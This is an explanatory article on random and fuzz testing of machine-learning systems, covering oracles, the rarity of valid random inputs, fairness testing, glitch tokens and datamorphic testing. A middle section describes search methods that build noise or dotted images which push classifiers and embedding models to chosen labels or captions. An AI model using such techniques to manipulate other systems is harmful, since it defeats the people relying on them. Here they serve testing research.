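# Random and fuzz testing of machine-learning systems with complex inputs such as faces and sentences

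## Random testing, fuzzing and the two things they need

Random testing means running a program on inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution and watching for failures. Fuzzing automates and extends this with a loop that generates or alters inputs, runs the program (the system under test) on each one, and keeps the inputs that expose failures or new behaviour. Programmers were already testing with random data in the 1950s, sometimes using punched cards from the trash, and fuzzing is now a routine way of finding security holes. Both techniques run into trouble when the system under test is a machine-learning model that takes face photographs or English sentences. In *Datamorphic Testing*, a technical report from Oxford Brookes University posted online in 2019, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2018) wrote that random and fuzz testing work well on data with a simple structure but are less suitable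 for inputs as complicated as face images, diagrams and natural-language sentences. They added that even when the inputs are simple, checking the output can be hard if the computation is complicated.

A sorting routine is easy to test with random inputs. Any list of whole numbers is a valid input, and a few lines of code can confirm that the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers. A tester can run a million random lists overnight and trust every failure. It is harder to test a program that uses age, income and loan amount to predict whether an applicant will repay. Random numbers still make passable applicants, but nobody knows which of these imaginary people would have repaid. With a face recogniser, even generating inputs is a problem, because random pixels don't make a face.

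Zhu and colleagues argued this from the nature of the software and did not measure how badly random testing does. Their experiment, on four face-recognition systems, tested the alternative they proposed. The requirement for a face recogniser is roughly "find the people in a picture and identify them from a database". Part of their argument is that engineers cannot refine this into a specification they could use to choose test cases or judge whether a given result is right.

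### Crashing UNIX with random characters

Fuzzing got its name from a class project, as the textbook chapter *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025) recounts. On a stormy night in 1988, Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was logged on to the office UNIX system from home over a dial-up line, and the weather put stray characters into his commands. Such noise was normal at the time, but Miller was surprised that it crashed text editors and other basic utilities, the standard programs that come with an operating system.

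Miller assigned the problem to a graduate class, and two of the students succeeded. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) tested 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX, though they tried only one program on one of the seven. Their tool, called fuzz, printed a stream of random characters, and a script fed the stream to each utility. They varied the length of the stream, from 1,000 to 100,000 characters for most programs, and whether it included unprintable control characters or the zero byte. After each run, the script looked for a core file, the memory dump that UNIX leaves when a program crashes. They counted a program as hung if it looped forever.

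Between 24 and 33 percent of the utilities crashed or hung on each system tested in full. IBM's AIX, which had already been through commercial product testing, did best, with 12 failures among 49 programs, and a Hewlett-Packard system did worst, with 25 among 75. Many of the faults were ordinary programming mistakes, such as writing past the end of an array, but some were more unusual. For example, one version of csh, a command shell, crashed on the string `!o%8f`, which a tester would be unlikely to type on purpose. The shell treated the exclamation mark as a request to repeat an earlier command, found no such command, and put the string into an error message. The printing routine then treated the `%8f` in the message as an instruction to print a number, but no number had been supplied.

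The method still finds failures. For *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020) updated the basic tools and ran them again on current systems. *Classic Fuzz Testing* (2025) gives their results as 9 failures among 74 utilities on Linux, 12 among 76 on macOS and 15 among 78 on FreeBSD.

No input should crash a utility. The utility may print an error message or, as UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability* allows, quietly exit. So a crash is a fault regardless of the input, and the operating system reports it with no extra work by the tester. These studies could therefore find faults without knowing, for example, the right output of an equation formatter on 100,000 characters of garbage.

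Fuzzing that only checks for crashes misses many wrong outputs. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* gives the example of a Java compiler that outputs the Gettysburg Address in Latin, which would pass as long as it didn't crash. The chapter therefore recommends fuzzing as only one tool among several.

### The fuzzing loop

Miller's tool made each input from nothing and forgot it afterwards. Many later fuzzers, such as the widely used AFL, alter existing inputs and learn something from each run:

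1. Choose a seed, meaning an existing input from a collection that the tester supplies at the start. For an image library this might be a folder of ordinary PNG files.
2. Mutate the seed: flip some bits, delete a block, overwrite a few bytes.
3. Run the system under test on the result.
4. Observe whether the system crashed or hung, and which parts of its code ran. (The fuzzer inserts markers into the program beforehand to record this.)
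5. Keep the mutated input as a new seed if it reached code that no earlier input had reached, and otherwise discard it. Then choose again, until time runs out.

Keeping the promising inputs can greatly reduce the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with four particular bytes. Random bytes get all four right about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program compares one byte at a time, and each successful comparison leads to new code, the fuzzer can keep an input with the first byte right and work on the second. With 256 possible values per byte, this takes roughly a thousand tries, and somewhat more in practice because some mutations change the wrong byte.

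Good seeds help for a similar reason. A typical program checks the format of its input, then works out which operation to run, and then runs it. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* points out that purely random bytes mostly exercise the format check, since the program rejects them there. To test a database more deeply, the chapter suggests beginning each line with a real keyword such as `select`, or keeping the whole query grammatical and randomising only the contents of its fields. So even for ordinary software, where random bytes are enough to find the first crashes, testers soon want inputs that pass the format check.

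### Valid inputs and test oracles

Fuzzing for wrong answers, as opposed to crashes, needs a supply of valid inputs and a test oracle.

An input to a learned system is valid if a competent person can confidently assign it one of the task's possible answers. For a program that sorts restaurant reviews into favourable and unfavourable, "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude" is a valid input, but "Soup the seven of under" is not, because no reader could say which category it belongs in. A correctly formatted file can still be an invalid input, such as a PNG picture of television static.

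A test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct, such as a written specification, a second program, a person or, more crudely, a crash detector. Cem Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, names the two kinds of mistake oracles make: a miss, where the tester believes that a faulty program passed, and a false alarm, where the tester believes that a program failed although it behaved properly. A crash detector misses many faults but raises hardly any false alarms, which makes it suitable for unattended testing. An oracle that wrongly rejected one correct output in a hundred would produce 10,000 false reports in a million runs for someone to read. Invalid inputs also cause false alarms, because they have no correct output against which to judge the program.

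The oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct when there is no practical source of correct answers. It predates modern machine learning. Testing usually assumes that somebody can say what the output should have been, and Elaine Weyuker's 1982 article *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* dealt with software for which this assumption does not hold. The article called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the right answer is possible in principle but too laborious in practice. The clearest example is a program written to find something out. *Machine Learning Testing*, a 2019 survey of 144 papers by Zhang, Harman and colleagues, quotes Davis and Weyuker as saying that nobody would need to write such a program if the correct answer were known.

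A tester can still check a "non-testable" program on the few inputs whose answers are known, but not on the thousands of arbitrary inputs that random testing produces. Weyuker suggested using a pseudo-oracle, a separately written program for the same task. If the two programs disagree, at least one of them has a mistake. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, note that this requires extra runs and that independently written programs can share the same error.

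### What changes when the program is a learned model

In machine learning, instead of writing the rules that turn an input into an answer, developers collect examples and run a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's answers fit the examples. The resulting program is called a model. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, called labels. A face recogniser's labels might be the names of a company's employees. A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can write whole paragraphs by repeatedly adding its prediction to the text and predicting again. Chatbots are language models with further training in answering people.

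Zhang and colleagues define the correctness of a model *h* as a probability:

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], with x drawn from D

Here D is the distribution of inputs that the system will receive in future, h(x) is the model's answer to the input x, and c(x) is the true answer. A tester needs a supply of valid inputs to draw x from D, and an oracle to compute c(x). Developers usually make do with a test set: they gather thousands of real inputs, pay people to label them, and count how often the model agrees with the labels. A fuzzer is supposed to go beyond the inputs that someone has already collected and labelled, so it needs another source of valid inputs and another oracle.

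Ordinary programs help testers recognise invalid inputs. A parser, the part of a compiler or database that reads text according to a grammar, returns an error when the text breaks the rules. A learned model has no such step. A typical image classifier takes 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in all. It multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers to compute a score for each label, then returns the label with the highest score. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the numbers depict anything, so the classifier returns a label for any array of the right shape, including static.

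Language models also accept any text. The software around the model splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model predicts a continuation from those pieces. A chatbot may reply that a message makes no sense, much as a face-recognition service may report that it found no face. But these replies are outputs of a learned system, so they can be wrong, and the program raises no error when it gives them.

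Wrong answers are just as hard to spot from outside, because a recogniser that takes one employee for another still returns a name from the list in the usual format. General-purpose oracles such as crash detectors are still useful, but mainly for finding crashes and computational errors, according to the Lamarr Institute's 2021 article *Fuzzy testing for AI systems*. Anything subtler usually needs an oracle made for the particular application. In the article's version of the fuzzing loop for learned models, the fuzzer draws an existing input, alters it (by blurring an image, say), and keeps the result if the model's prediction is wrong or if the input drives the model into internal states that earlier tests had not reached. The loop is almost the same as AFL's, except that it looks for wrong predictions instead of crashes, so somebody has to know the right prediction. Researchers have since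 applied fuzzing to image captioning and question answering. For language models that take images along with text, though, *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes fuzzing-based evaluation as at an early stage.

Marijan and Gotlieb add that a learned system can give different outputs for the same input on consecutive runs, so a tester cannot fix the expected output in advance. This applies fully to chatbots, which usually choose their words partly at random. It matters less for a fixed classifier, which normally computes the same function every time. The tester's only problem there is that nobody has written down what that function should be.

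Zhang and colleagues say that false alarms are rare in traditional testing but prevalent in the testing of learned systems, which they attribute to the lack of reliable oracles. Bad inputs also cause false alarms. If a fuzzer blurs a photograph until no human could recognise the face, and then reports the recogniser's answer as a failure, it has not found a fault in the recogniser.

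## Why random data almost never forms an image, a diagram or a sentence

A tester who fuzzes a face recogniser or a chatbot for wrong answers needs valid inputs, which random pixels or letters almost never form. According to Wan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Testing of Software that Uses Machine Learning APIs*, random generation cannot produce realistic inputs. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, describe meaningful images as a tiny portion of all possible combinations of pixels. Neither paper gives the proportion, but we can estimate it from rough counts of the possible inputs and the meaningful ones.

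### Counting English strings

There are 27^50 strings of 50 characters in which each character is one of the 26 letters or a space. Counts this large are easier to handle in bits. Since n bits distinguish 2^n possibilities, a character drawn at random from 27 carries log2(27), or about 4.755, bits, and 50 such characters carry about 238 bits.

English carries much less information per character than random text, because a reader can often guess what comes next. To measure this, Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) had a subject guess a passage one character at a time, trying each character until the guess was right. With 100 characters of context, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. An identical guesser could rebuild the passage from a list of how many guesses each character took, so the list contains the same information as the passage. The list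 also compresses well, because it consists mostly of ones. From how often each number of guesses occurred, Shannon estimated that a character of English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits if the reader knows about 100 characters before it.

Text that carries 1.3 bits per character has roughly 2^(1.3n) typical strings of length n. For n = 50 this gives

share of typical English = 2^(1.3 × 50) / 2^(4.755 × 50) ≈ 2^-173

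or about one random string in 2^173. This is too pessimistic, because the reader has little to go on at the start of a string. Shannon's upper estimate is 4.03 bits for the first character and still about 2 for the fifteenth. His upper estimates for the first 15 characters add up to 37 bits, and the other 35 characters carry somewhere between 1.3 and 2.1 bits each. A better answer is therefore between 1 in 2^127 and 1 in 2^155. Even at 2^127, a tester generating a billion strings per second would wait about 5 × 10^21 years, on average, for the first typical one.

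Once there is plenty of context, each extra character makes a random string about 11 times less likely to read as English, based on Shannon's upper estimate of the information in English. Newer estimates fall within or near his range. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) gives 0.77 bits per character for long human prose in the same 27 symbols, which would make the factor about 16, and 0.74 bits for prose by OpenAI's GPT-5. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used a language model's predictions instead of a human guesser and got a value consistent with 1 bit per character.

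### Counting diagrams

An organisation chart is usually a tree, which means all its boxes are connected and the lines form no loops. If a tester makes random diagrams of 10 labelled boxes by flipping a coin for each of the 45 possible lines between two boxes, there are 2^45 possible diagrams, or about 3.5 × 10^13. Cayley's formula gives the number of trees on n labelled boxes as n^(n-2), which is 10^8 here, so about 3 random diagrams in a million are trees. That share is high enough for fuzzing, because a short program can recognise a tree and a computer can check millions of small diagrams quickly. But with 20 boxes there are 190 possible lines and 20^18 trees, and the share falls to about 2 in 10^34.

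These odds depend heavily on how the tester generates the diagrams. A tree with 10 boxes always has exactly 9 lines. If the tester picks 9 of the 45 possible lines at random, about 11 percent of the diagrams are trees. With 20 boxes and 19 lines, the share is about 0.4 percent, which is still usable. Fixing the number of lines improves the odds for 20 boxes by a factor of about 10^31. A grammar can build in all the rules, so every diagram it generated would be valid.

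### Counting photographs

For images there is no formula like Cayley's, but there are models that can stand in for Shannon's guesser. A density model is a model trained to assign a probability to every possible picture. If it assigns probability p to a picture made of n colour values, the picture costs -log2(p)/n bits per value. Let b be the average cost over real photographs that were not in the training data. There are then roughly 2^(bn) typical photographs among the 2^(8n) possible pictures, because each colour value is usually stored in 8 bits, so

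share of typical photographs ≈ 2^-((8-b)n)

Shen, Gan and Ling (2025), in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, report 2.91 bits per colour value on 64 × 64 pixel photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Each photograph has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 colour values. A random picture takes 8 bits per value, which is 5.09 more. Over 12,288 values the difference is about 62,546 bits, so about one random picture in 2^62,546, a number with almost 19,000 digits, is a typical photograph.

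The exponent depends on the density model. With PixelCNN, an older model that needs 3.57 bits per value for pictures of the same size, it would be 54,436. A better model would raise it, because an imperfect model overestimates the information in a photograph and therefore the number of typical photographs. Larger pictures also have larger exponents. At 128 by 128 pixels, Shen and colleagues' model needs 2.59 bits per value and there are four times as many values, so the exponent rises to about 266,000.

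### Typical data and valid inputs

The calculations for text and photographs count typical data, which is not the same as the valid inputs a tester needs. "Teh soup was cold adn the wayter was rood" is far from typical English, but any reader can tell it is an unfavourable review. "Of the committee that had been" is typical English but useless as a restaurant review. Riccio and Tonella point out that a digitally altered picture of a dog may look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal, while an ordinary photograph of a car is an invalid input for a classifier of animals. Only the calculation for trees counts valid inputs, and only if the program under test accepts every tree.

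Randomising the last four of the eight bits in every colour value of a 64 by 64 photograph changes no value by more than 15 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the picture becomes grainy but normally stays recognisable. A single photograph has 2^49,152 such variants, far more than the total of about 2^35,758 typical photographs estimated above.

So 1 in 2^62,546 greatly understates the share of valid pictures. But counting the grainy variants doesn't make random testing practical. Even if each of the 2^35,758 typical photographs had its own 2^49,152 variants, with no overlap, these would make up only one picture in 2^13,394. This total isn't an upper limit on the number of valid inputs, because it leaves out drawings, cartoons and more heavily damaged photographs, and a density model offers no way to count all valid inputs. Still, random pixels can be an impractical source of meaningful pictures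 even when "meaningful" is defined very broadly.

The counts also assume that every character or colour value is drawn independently and uniformly. Random pictures drawn in other ways can resemble real images more often than static does. *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024), a study of why people see faces in clouds and electrical sockets, presents a mathematical model in which a random process is much more likely to produce something face-like if it has the right mixture of coarse and fine detail. Generative models learn the whole distribution of the data, which makes them much more likely again to produce realistic inputs.

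Even a valid input may be irrelevant to the program. Wan and colleagues describe Phoenix, an application that sends a photograph to Google's image-labelling service and sounds an alarm if one of the top three labels contains the word "fire". Random inputs rarely show fire, so they leave the alarm code untested. Wan and colleagues built a tool that finds suitable inputs, for example by looking up "fire" in an image search engine, and tried it on 63 applications. It exercised 21 to 38 percent more of the branches in their code than random fuzzing or inputs taken from machine-learning training sets. The gap is moderate because much of an application's code runs whatever the picture shows.

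### What image models do with noise

In the well-known paper *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced static that a leading classifier labelled as a familiar object with over 99 percent confidence. They found the images by an evolutionary search, which started with random pixels, altered the images repeatedly, and kept whichever image scored highest for each category. The result therefore doesn't show that classifiers are confident about random noise in general, though people sometimes read it that way.

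After 20,000 rounds, the evolved static reached a median confidence of only 21.59 percent on AlexNet, a classifier with 1,000 categories, though it did reach 99 percent for 45 of them. A second search, which evolved regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes, reached a median of 88.11 percent in 5,000 rounds. A small network that classifies handwritten digits was much easier to fool, reaching 99.99 percent confidence in fewer than 50 rounds.

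Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiments on newer classifiers. With about 8,000 tries per category, the search for static reached a median confidence of 26 percent on AlexNet, 29 percent on ResNet-50 and 95 percent on ViT-B/16, the most modern of the three. They also tried a simpler search that starts from a black picture, changes one random colour value at a time, and keeps the change if confidence in the chosen category rises. This search reached 99.6 percent confidence on ViT-B/16 while changing under 4 percent of the picture. Retraining the classifiers with an added category for fooling images did not stop the simpler search, although they gave it three times as many tries against the retrained versions.

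Later models that do not classify have the same weakness. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenCLIP and DINOv3, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that other software uses to find similar pictures or matching captions. The researchers started with a white picture and used a search to select which colour values to change. Changing about 0.3 percent of the values made OpenCLIP rank a chosen caption first out of 1,000 in 94.1 percent of cases. Changing about 0.6 percent made DINOv3 rank the chosen category first in 85.8 percent of cases. To a person, the results look like blank paper with a few coloured dots. Dots placed at random did not have this effect.

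The model's labels for these images aren't errors in the usual sense, because none of the categories is correct for a picture of coloured dots. Blind random testing would also be unlikely to find such images, since finding them took thousands of guided tries. They are still a strong reason not to use a model's own confidence, or its own measure of similarity, to decide whether a generated picture shows anything.

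Models that answer questions about pictures can at least answer that they don't know. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) gave seven such models the option "unknown" and showed them pictures mixed with 75 percent random noise. Qwen3-32B chose "unknown" for 81 percent of the questions, Gemma-12B for 78 percent, Molmo-7B for 16 percent, and the other four for 3 percent or less. Answering was not always a mistake, since a quarter of the picture was still in the mixture and most of the models had stayed well above chance in a similar test without the extra option. But when Lan and colleagues removed the picture altogether, six of the models never chose "unknown", and the seventh chose it for 11 percent of the questions.

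*MIRAGE* and related work study this last behaviour in open-ended answers. *MIRAGE* (2026) asks questions about pictures that were not supplied, and counts every response that neither mentions the missing picture nor expresses uncertainty. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes such answers as confident and often correct, which is possible when the wording of a question gives the answer away. A fuzzer that replaced pictures with noise could therefore record a string of correct answers that the model had based on the questions alone. On the benchmarks that Lan and colleagues used, the questions did not give away enough to guess from, and accuracy without a picture fell to about chance.

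### What language models do with gibberish

For *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models random prompts of 40 tokens, the pieces of text in a model's vocabulary. For each prompt, they drew 200 random numbers, turned them into 40 points in the space where a small helper model represents its tokens, and took the token nearest each point, so the tokens were not drawn uniformly. They then estimated the probability that an answer would run to at least 20,000 tokens. Where such long answers were rare, they used a stepwise search instead of counting.

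The table gives some of their estimates, all with Qwen3-0.6B as the helper model.

| Model | Chance of an answer of 20,000 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% (all 200 prompts) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% |

In nearly all of its longest responses, GPT-5.4 used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. A safety filter blocked 73 percent of the random prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some other models wrote that they were confused or ought to ask for clarification, and then carried on.

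These percentages apply only to one way of drawing prompts. With a different helper model, some of the estimates changed by a factor of up to 100, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates for ordinary use. Still, the meaningless inputs exposed real faults. A 20,000-token reply to 40 random tokens wastes money whatever the right reply would have been, so the tester only has to measure the reply's length. The same reasoning let Miller's students test UNIX utilities with random characters.

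### Tasks for which random inputs work

Some machine-learning programs take inputs that are much easier to generate than pictures or prose. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, a tool for testing software that makes decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. Themis generates an applicant by choosing a random value for each attribute, then changes only a protected attribute such as race or sex and checks whether the decision changes. The tester doesn't need to know whether the applicant deserved the loan, because a decision that changes when only race does is objectionable either way.

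Such a test produces a percentage, which random sampling estimates very well. With 385 random applicants, a tester can estimate the share whose decision changes to within 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, however many attributes there are. Galhotra and colleagues applied Themis to 20 systems, including 12 from earlier work that aimed to avoid discrimination, and found that some of the methods for removing discrimination failed badly.

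*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) presents Aequitas, which also begins with random sampling. Once it has found some applicants who receive unequal treatment, it makes small changes to their data to find more. In experiments on six classifiers, up to 70 percent of the inputs it generated revealed discrimination. Because Aequitas searches for such inputs, this percentage does not measure how many real applicants would be affected.

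If a tester picks each applicant's age, education and marital status independently at random, some applicants will be implausible, such as a widowed 17-year-old with a doctorate. Unequal treatment of such a person may never matter in practice. But a table of ten attributes has few enough constraints that many random rows are plausible, and the tester can write rules to exclude the least plausible of the rest.

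Some tasks for language models also make sense for any string, such as repeating it. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that some of OpenAI's models could not repeat certain tokens from their own vocabulary. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user, one model answered "distribute". This probably happened because the name was common in the text the developers used to build the vocabulary but rare or absent in the training text, so the model had learned almost nothing about the token.

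A vocabulary usually has between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand tokens, so a tester can check all of them instead of sampling. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, did this for many models. They scored each token using the model's weights, which change little for tokens that seldom occur in training, and then asked the model to repeat the most suspicious ones. They found badly trained tokens in models from many developers. The test oracle is a simple string comparison, which works equally well on words, fragments of words and strings of punctuation.

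Tasks about individual characters have the same advantage, because a short program can work out the answer for any string. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compared English with random lower-case strings on such tasks, in 197 combinations of model, task and settings. The results differed significantly in only 25 combinations, but the random strings were easier in 23 of those. A tester who used only random strings might therefore somewhat overestimate how well a model handles real words.

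### Fuzzing the libraries beneath the models

Developers rarely write a model's arithmetic themselves and instead call functions from a library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, so a fault in the library can affect every model built on it. These functions mostly take tensors, which are arrays of numbers with one or more dimensions. A function usually accepts any numbers in a tensor but restricts the tensor's shape. For example, PyTorch's `torch.bmm` multiplies two stacks of matrices, so both inputs must have three dimensions, and certain lengths must match.

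If the shapes are wrong, the function raises an exception that the calling program can catch. This gives the fuzzer a way to check whether an input is valid, which a trained model lacks. But a hard crash is a fault even if the input was wrong. Fuzzers can also look for arithmetic errors by comparing the results of the same calculation on two processors or libraries.

In *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning*, Molina, Naziri and colleagues (2026) found that ACETest, an existing fuzzer that extracts input rules from a library's source code, produced valid calls 29 percent of the time. They then made 10,000 random or systematically varied calls to each of 183 functions, recorded which calls raised an exception, and trained a small classifier to predict exceptions from the input shapes and other arguments. When ACETest skipped the calls that the classifier rejected, the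 valid share rose to 61 percent.

The improvement matters because invalid calls take time to run. For one TensorFlow function, ACETest alone ran 5,000 calls in 32 seconds, of which 235 were valid. With the classifier, it ran 332 calls in 10 seconds, of which 143 were valid, so it produced valid calls about twice as fast. The classifier also filtered out some valid calls, and some of those might have exposed a fault. Across the study, ACETest with the classifier reported over 90 percent of the bugs, as long as at least a tenth of the training examples were valid calls. The method also relies on the library's own checks. If a function wrongly rejects a legitimate tensor, the classifier learns to avoid the input that would have revealed the mistake.

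Whether random data forms a valid input depends less on the input's size than on how strongly its parts constrain one another. A tensor with a million random entries is a valid input for matrix multiplication, but a random diagram with 20 boxes is almost never a tree. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels must be consistent, and in a sentence each word limits the next, but the attributes of a loan applicant are only loosely related and the entries of a tensor need not be related at all. The successful tests also all have an oracle that either works without the right answer for each input or can compute it trivially. These oracles check for a changed decision, a failed repetition, a runaway reply or a crash. Zhu and colleagues' claim about complicated inputs holds for the tasks they had in mind, such as identifying a face, where the parts of an input constrain one another strongly and random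 data has no such oracle. It does not hold for every test of a system that takes sentences, since even random tokens can show that a chatbot fails to stop.

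## Starting from real inputs: finding them and altering them

Random data rarely forms a face or a sentence, so testers usually start with real ones. They can search for real inputs that should produce a particular answer, or they can change a real input.

### Searching for inputs with a known answer

Wan and colleagues tried the tool Keeper on Phoenix, the fire-alarm application that relies on Google's image labels. Keeper works backwards from the application's code. Symbolic execution, an established way of finding inputs that reach each branch of a program, treats the input as an unknown and collects the conditions that the program places on it. This is impractical for an image classifier, because the conditions would involve billions of arithmetic operations. Keeper skips the call to the classifier and treats the classifier's output as the unknown. For Phoenix's alarm branch, the only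 condition it then has to solve is that a label must contain "fire".

Next, Keeper searches Bing's images for "fire" to find pictures that should receive this label. Wan and colleagues call the search engine a pseudo-inverse of the classifier, because it goes from a label to pictures and the classifier goes from a picture to labels. The search term is also the expected label, so the tester can detect a failure when the classifier gives one of these pictures a different label. Wan and colleagues chose a search engine from a different company to make it less likely that both systems share the same mistakes.

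Keeper uses other pseudo-inverses for other tasks. For applications that read text in photographs, it prints the wanted text onto pictures in several fonts. For speech recognition, it uses a speech synthesiser, and for judging the mood of a text, it draws on 1.6 million labelled tweets.

The top search results for a word often look alike. In *Keeper*, an extended account from 2024, Wan, Liu and colleagues mention that "paper" mostly returns notebook pages, so the tool also searches for related phrases such as "paper artwork". For a property-management application, "wall" returned only brick walls, but "office wall" returned the indoor walls the application was meant for.

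Keeper reports a failure when fewer than 75 percent of the pictures it found for a branch reach that branch. A single wrong label doesn't count as a failure, because classifiers and search engines both make occasional mistakes. Only 41 percent of the fire pictures set off Phoenix's alarm. In a program for sorting rubbish, only 13 percent of the pictures found for the recycling branch reached it.

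Phoenix's trouble was partly that it ignored the label "flame", which Google often returned. Keeper suggested also accepting "flame" and "ash", which raised the share to 85 percent, and Wan and colleagues report no false alarms on the test pictures. But the repaired code, as printed, looks for the letters "ash" anywhere in Google's top three labels, so a photograph labelled "washing machine" would also set off the alarm. Keeper is unlikely to reveal this bug because it tests branches that require no particular label with a blank image and random pictures.

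In a trial on 104 applications, Keeper found 74 failures in 45 of them:

- 51 were branches that too few of the right inputs reached, or that mixed up positive and negative texts.
- 13 were crashes and similar errors.
- 10 were conditions that could never work properly. For example, a weather application waited for the label "gloves", but Google's label is "glove".

Three other methods, including fuzzing, found between 5 and 7 failures each. This comparison favors Keeper because the other methods supplied inputs without expected answers, so they could only detect crashes and similar errors. The choice of a 75 percent threshold did not affect the results very strongly. A threshold of 95 percent would have added 12 reports, and 60 percent would have removed 5. When 100 people compared the original and repaired versions of four applications, 20 to 26 percent disagreed with the tool and preferred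 the original.

Microsoft retired its public Bing Search APIs in August 2025, so a tester rebuilding Keeper would probably need another search service. A more basic limitation is that a search can't change one feature of a picture and keep the rest the same. If a tester starts with a photograph of a man without glasses and searches for "man with glasses", the search finds a different man. If a recogniser fails on the new picture, the tester can't tell whether the glasses caused the failure.

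### Altering inputs

To find out what the glasses do, a tester can add glasses to a photograph and leave the rest alone. Zhu and colleagues call this kind of change a datamorphism. Let D be the set of inputs that the program is meant to take, and let L be a set of settings, such as styles of glasses. A datamorphism φ takes k existing inputs and one setting and returns a new input. It has an applicability condition V, which says when a tester may use it, and it must satisfy

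if V(x1, ..., xk, l) is true, then φ(x1, ..., xk, l) is in D

For adding glasses, k is 1, and V might require the eyes to be visible. Blending two faces would be a datamorphism with k = 2. Whether a change applies also depends on how the system is used. Zhu and colleagues point out that adding glasses makes no sense for an automatic passport gate that requires travellers to take them off.

The definition only guarantees that the altered input is of the right kind. If D is the set of face photographs, a change that turned one person into another would qualify. The tester has to state separately that the correct answer stays the same, using a metamorphic relation, which is a rule about how the outputs for the seed and the altered input should be related.

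Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing seeds and changes by listing the conditions in which people will use the system and dividing them into normal and abnormal. The tester collects seeds for the normal conditions, which at a passport gate might be a recent passport photograph and a bare face, in people of different ages, sexes and ethnic backgrounds. Abnormal conditions, such as heavy makeup or dust on the lens, become datamorphisms. If no software can produce an abnormal condition convincingly, the tester must collect real examples of it.

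### Combining changes

The simplest strategy is to pick a seed and a change at random, make one test from them, and repeat until there are enough tests. The most thorough is to apply every possible set of changes to every seed. Zhu, Bayley and colleagues (2019) give an algorithm for this in *Morphy*. It applies the first change to every seed and adds the results to the collection, then applies the second change to the enlarged collection, and so on. If every change takes a single input, each round doubles the collection. With 200 faces and 13 changes, this gives 200 × 2^13 = 1,638,400 pictures, which would take 19 days to test at one per second.

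Combinatorial strategies need fewer tests. In 1-way coverage, every change must appear in at least one test for each seed, and in 2-way coverage, every pair of changes must appear together. If the order of the changes doesn't matter, one picture per seed with all 13 changes meets both requirements, but it can be nearly useless because some changes cancel others. For example, a face can't show both baldness and a blond fringe. Making a separate picture for each pair, and leaving out pairs that cancel each other, is safer and takes at most 78 pictures per seed.

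An exploratory strategy uses the result of one test to choose the next. Zhu and Bayley (2021), in *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, start with two inputs that a classifier puts in different classes and test the midpoint between them. The midpoint's class must differ from at least one of the original two, so that pair becomes the new starting point. For points on a plane, each step halves the distance, so if the first two points are a distance d apart, then after n steps

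distance ≤ d / 2^n

and 20 steps reduce it by a factor of about a million. In an example with three classes, 641 of 1,000 random pairs led to a boundary. In another version, the search wanders from a single point in random steps until the class changes, and this found a boundary in 805 of 1,000 attempts.

The search needs no test oracle, but every classifier has boundaries, so finding one doesn't show a failure. Somebody still has to judge whether the boundaries are in the right places. Zhu and Bayley tested the method on classifiers that take a list of features, where a midpoint is usually easy to interpret. A midpoint between two photographs is harder to interpret, because averaging them pixel by pixel produces a double exposure.

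### Typical changes to images

Many image changes imitate what happens with real cameras. A program can brighten a photograph by adding the same amount to every colour value. Because values can't exceed 255, adding 80 turns every value from 175 upwards into 255, and a pale face in front of a window may lose its features.

To rotate a photograph, the program works out where each pixel of the new picture lay in the old one and averages the nearest old pixels. Turning a square photograph by 15 degrees within the same frame leaves about 10 percent of the frame empty, at the corners. If the program fills the corners with black, the black may cause a wrong answer that the tester blames on the angle. Rotation can also change the right answer, since a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9.

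Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so the same setting degrades a small face more than a large one. Averaging over a square 9 pixels wide hardly affects a face 500 pixels wide, but it can erase the eyes from a face 30 pixels wide.

For occlusion, the program covers part of the picture with a grey rectangle or an object such as a scarf. The position often matters more than the size. A large rectangle may hide only background, while a narrow strip across the eyes hides much of what people use to recognise a face. Covering the left edge of a handwritten 8 can make it look like a 3.

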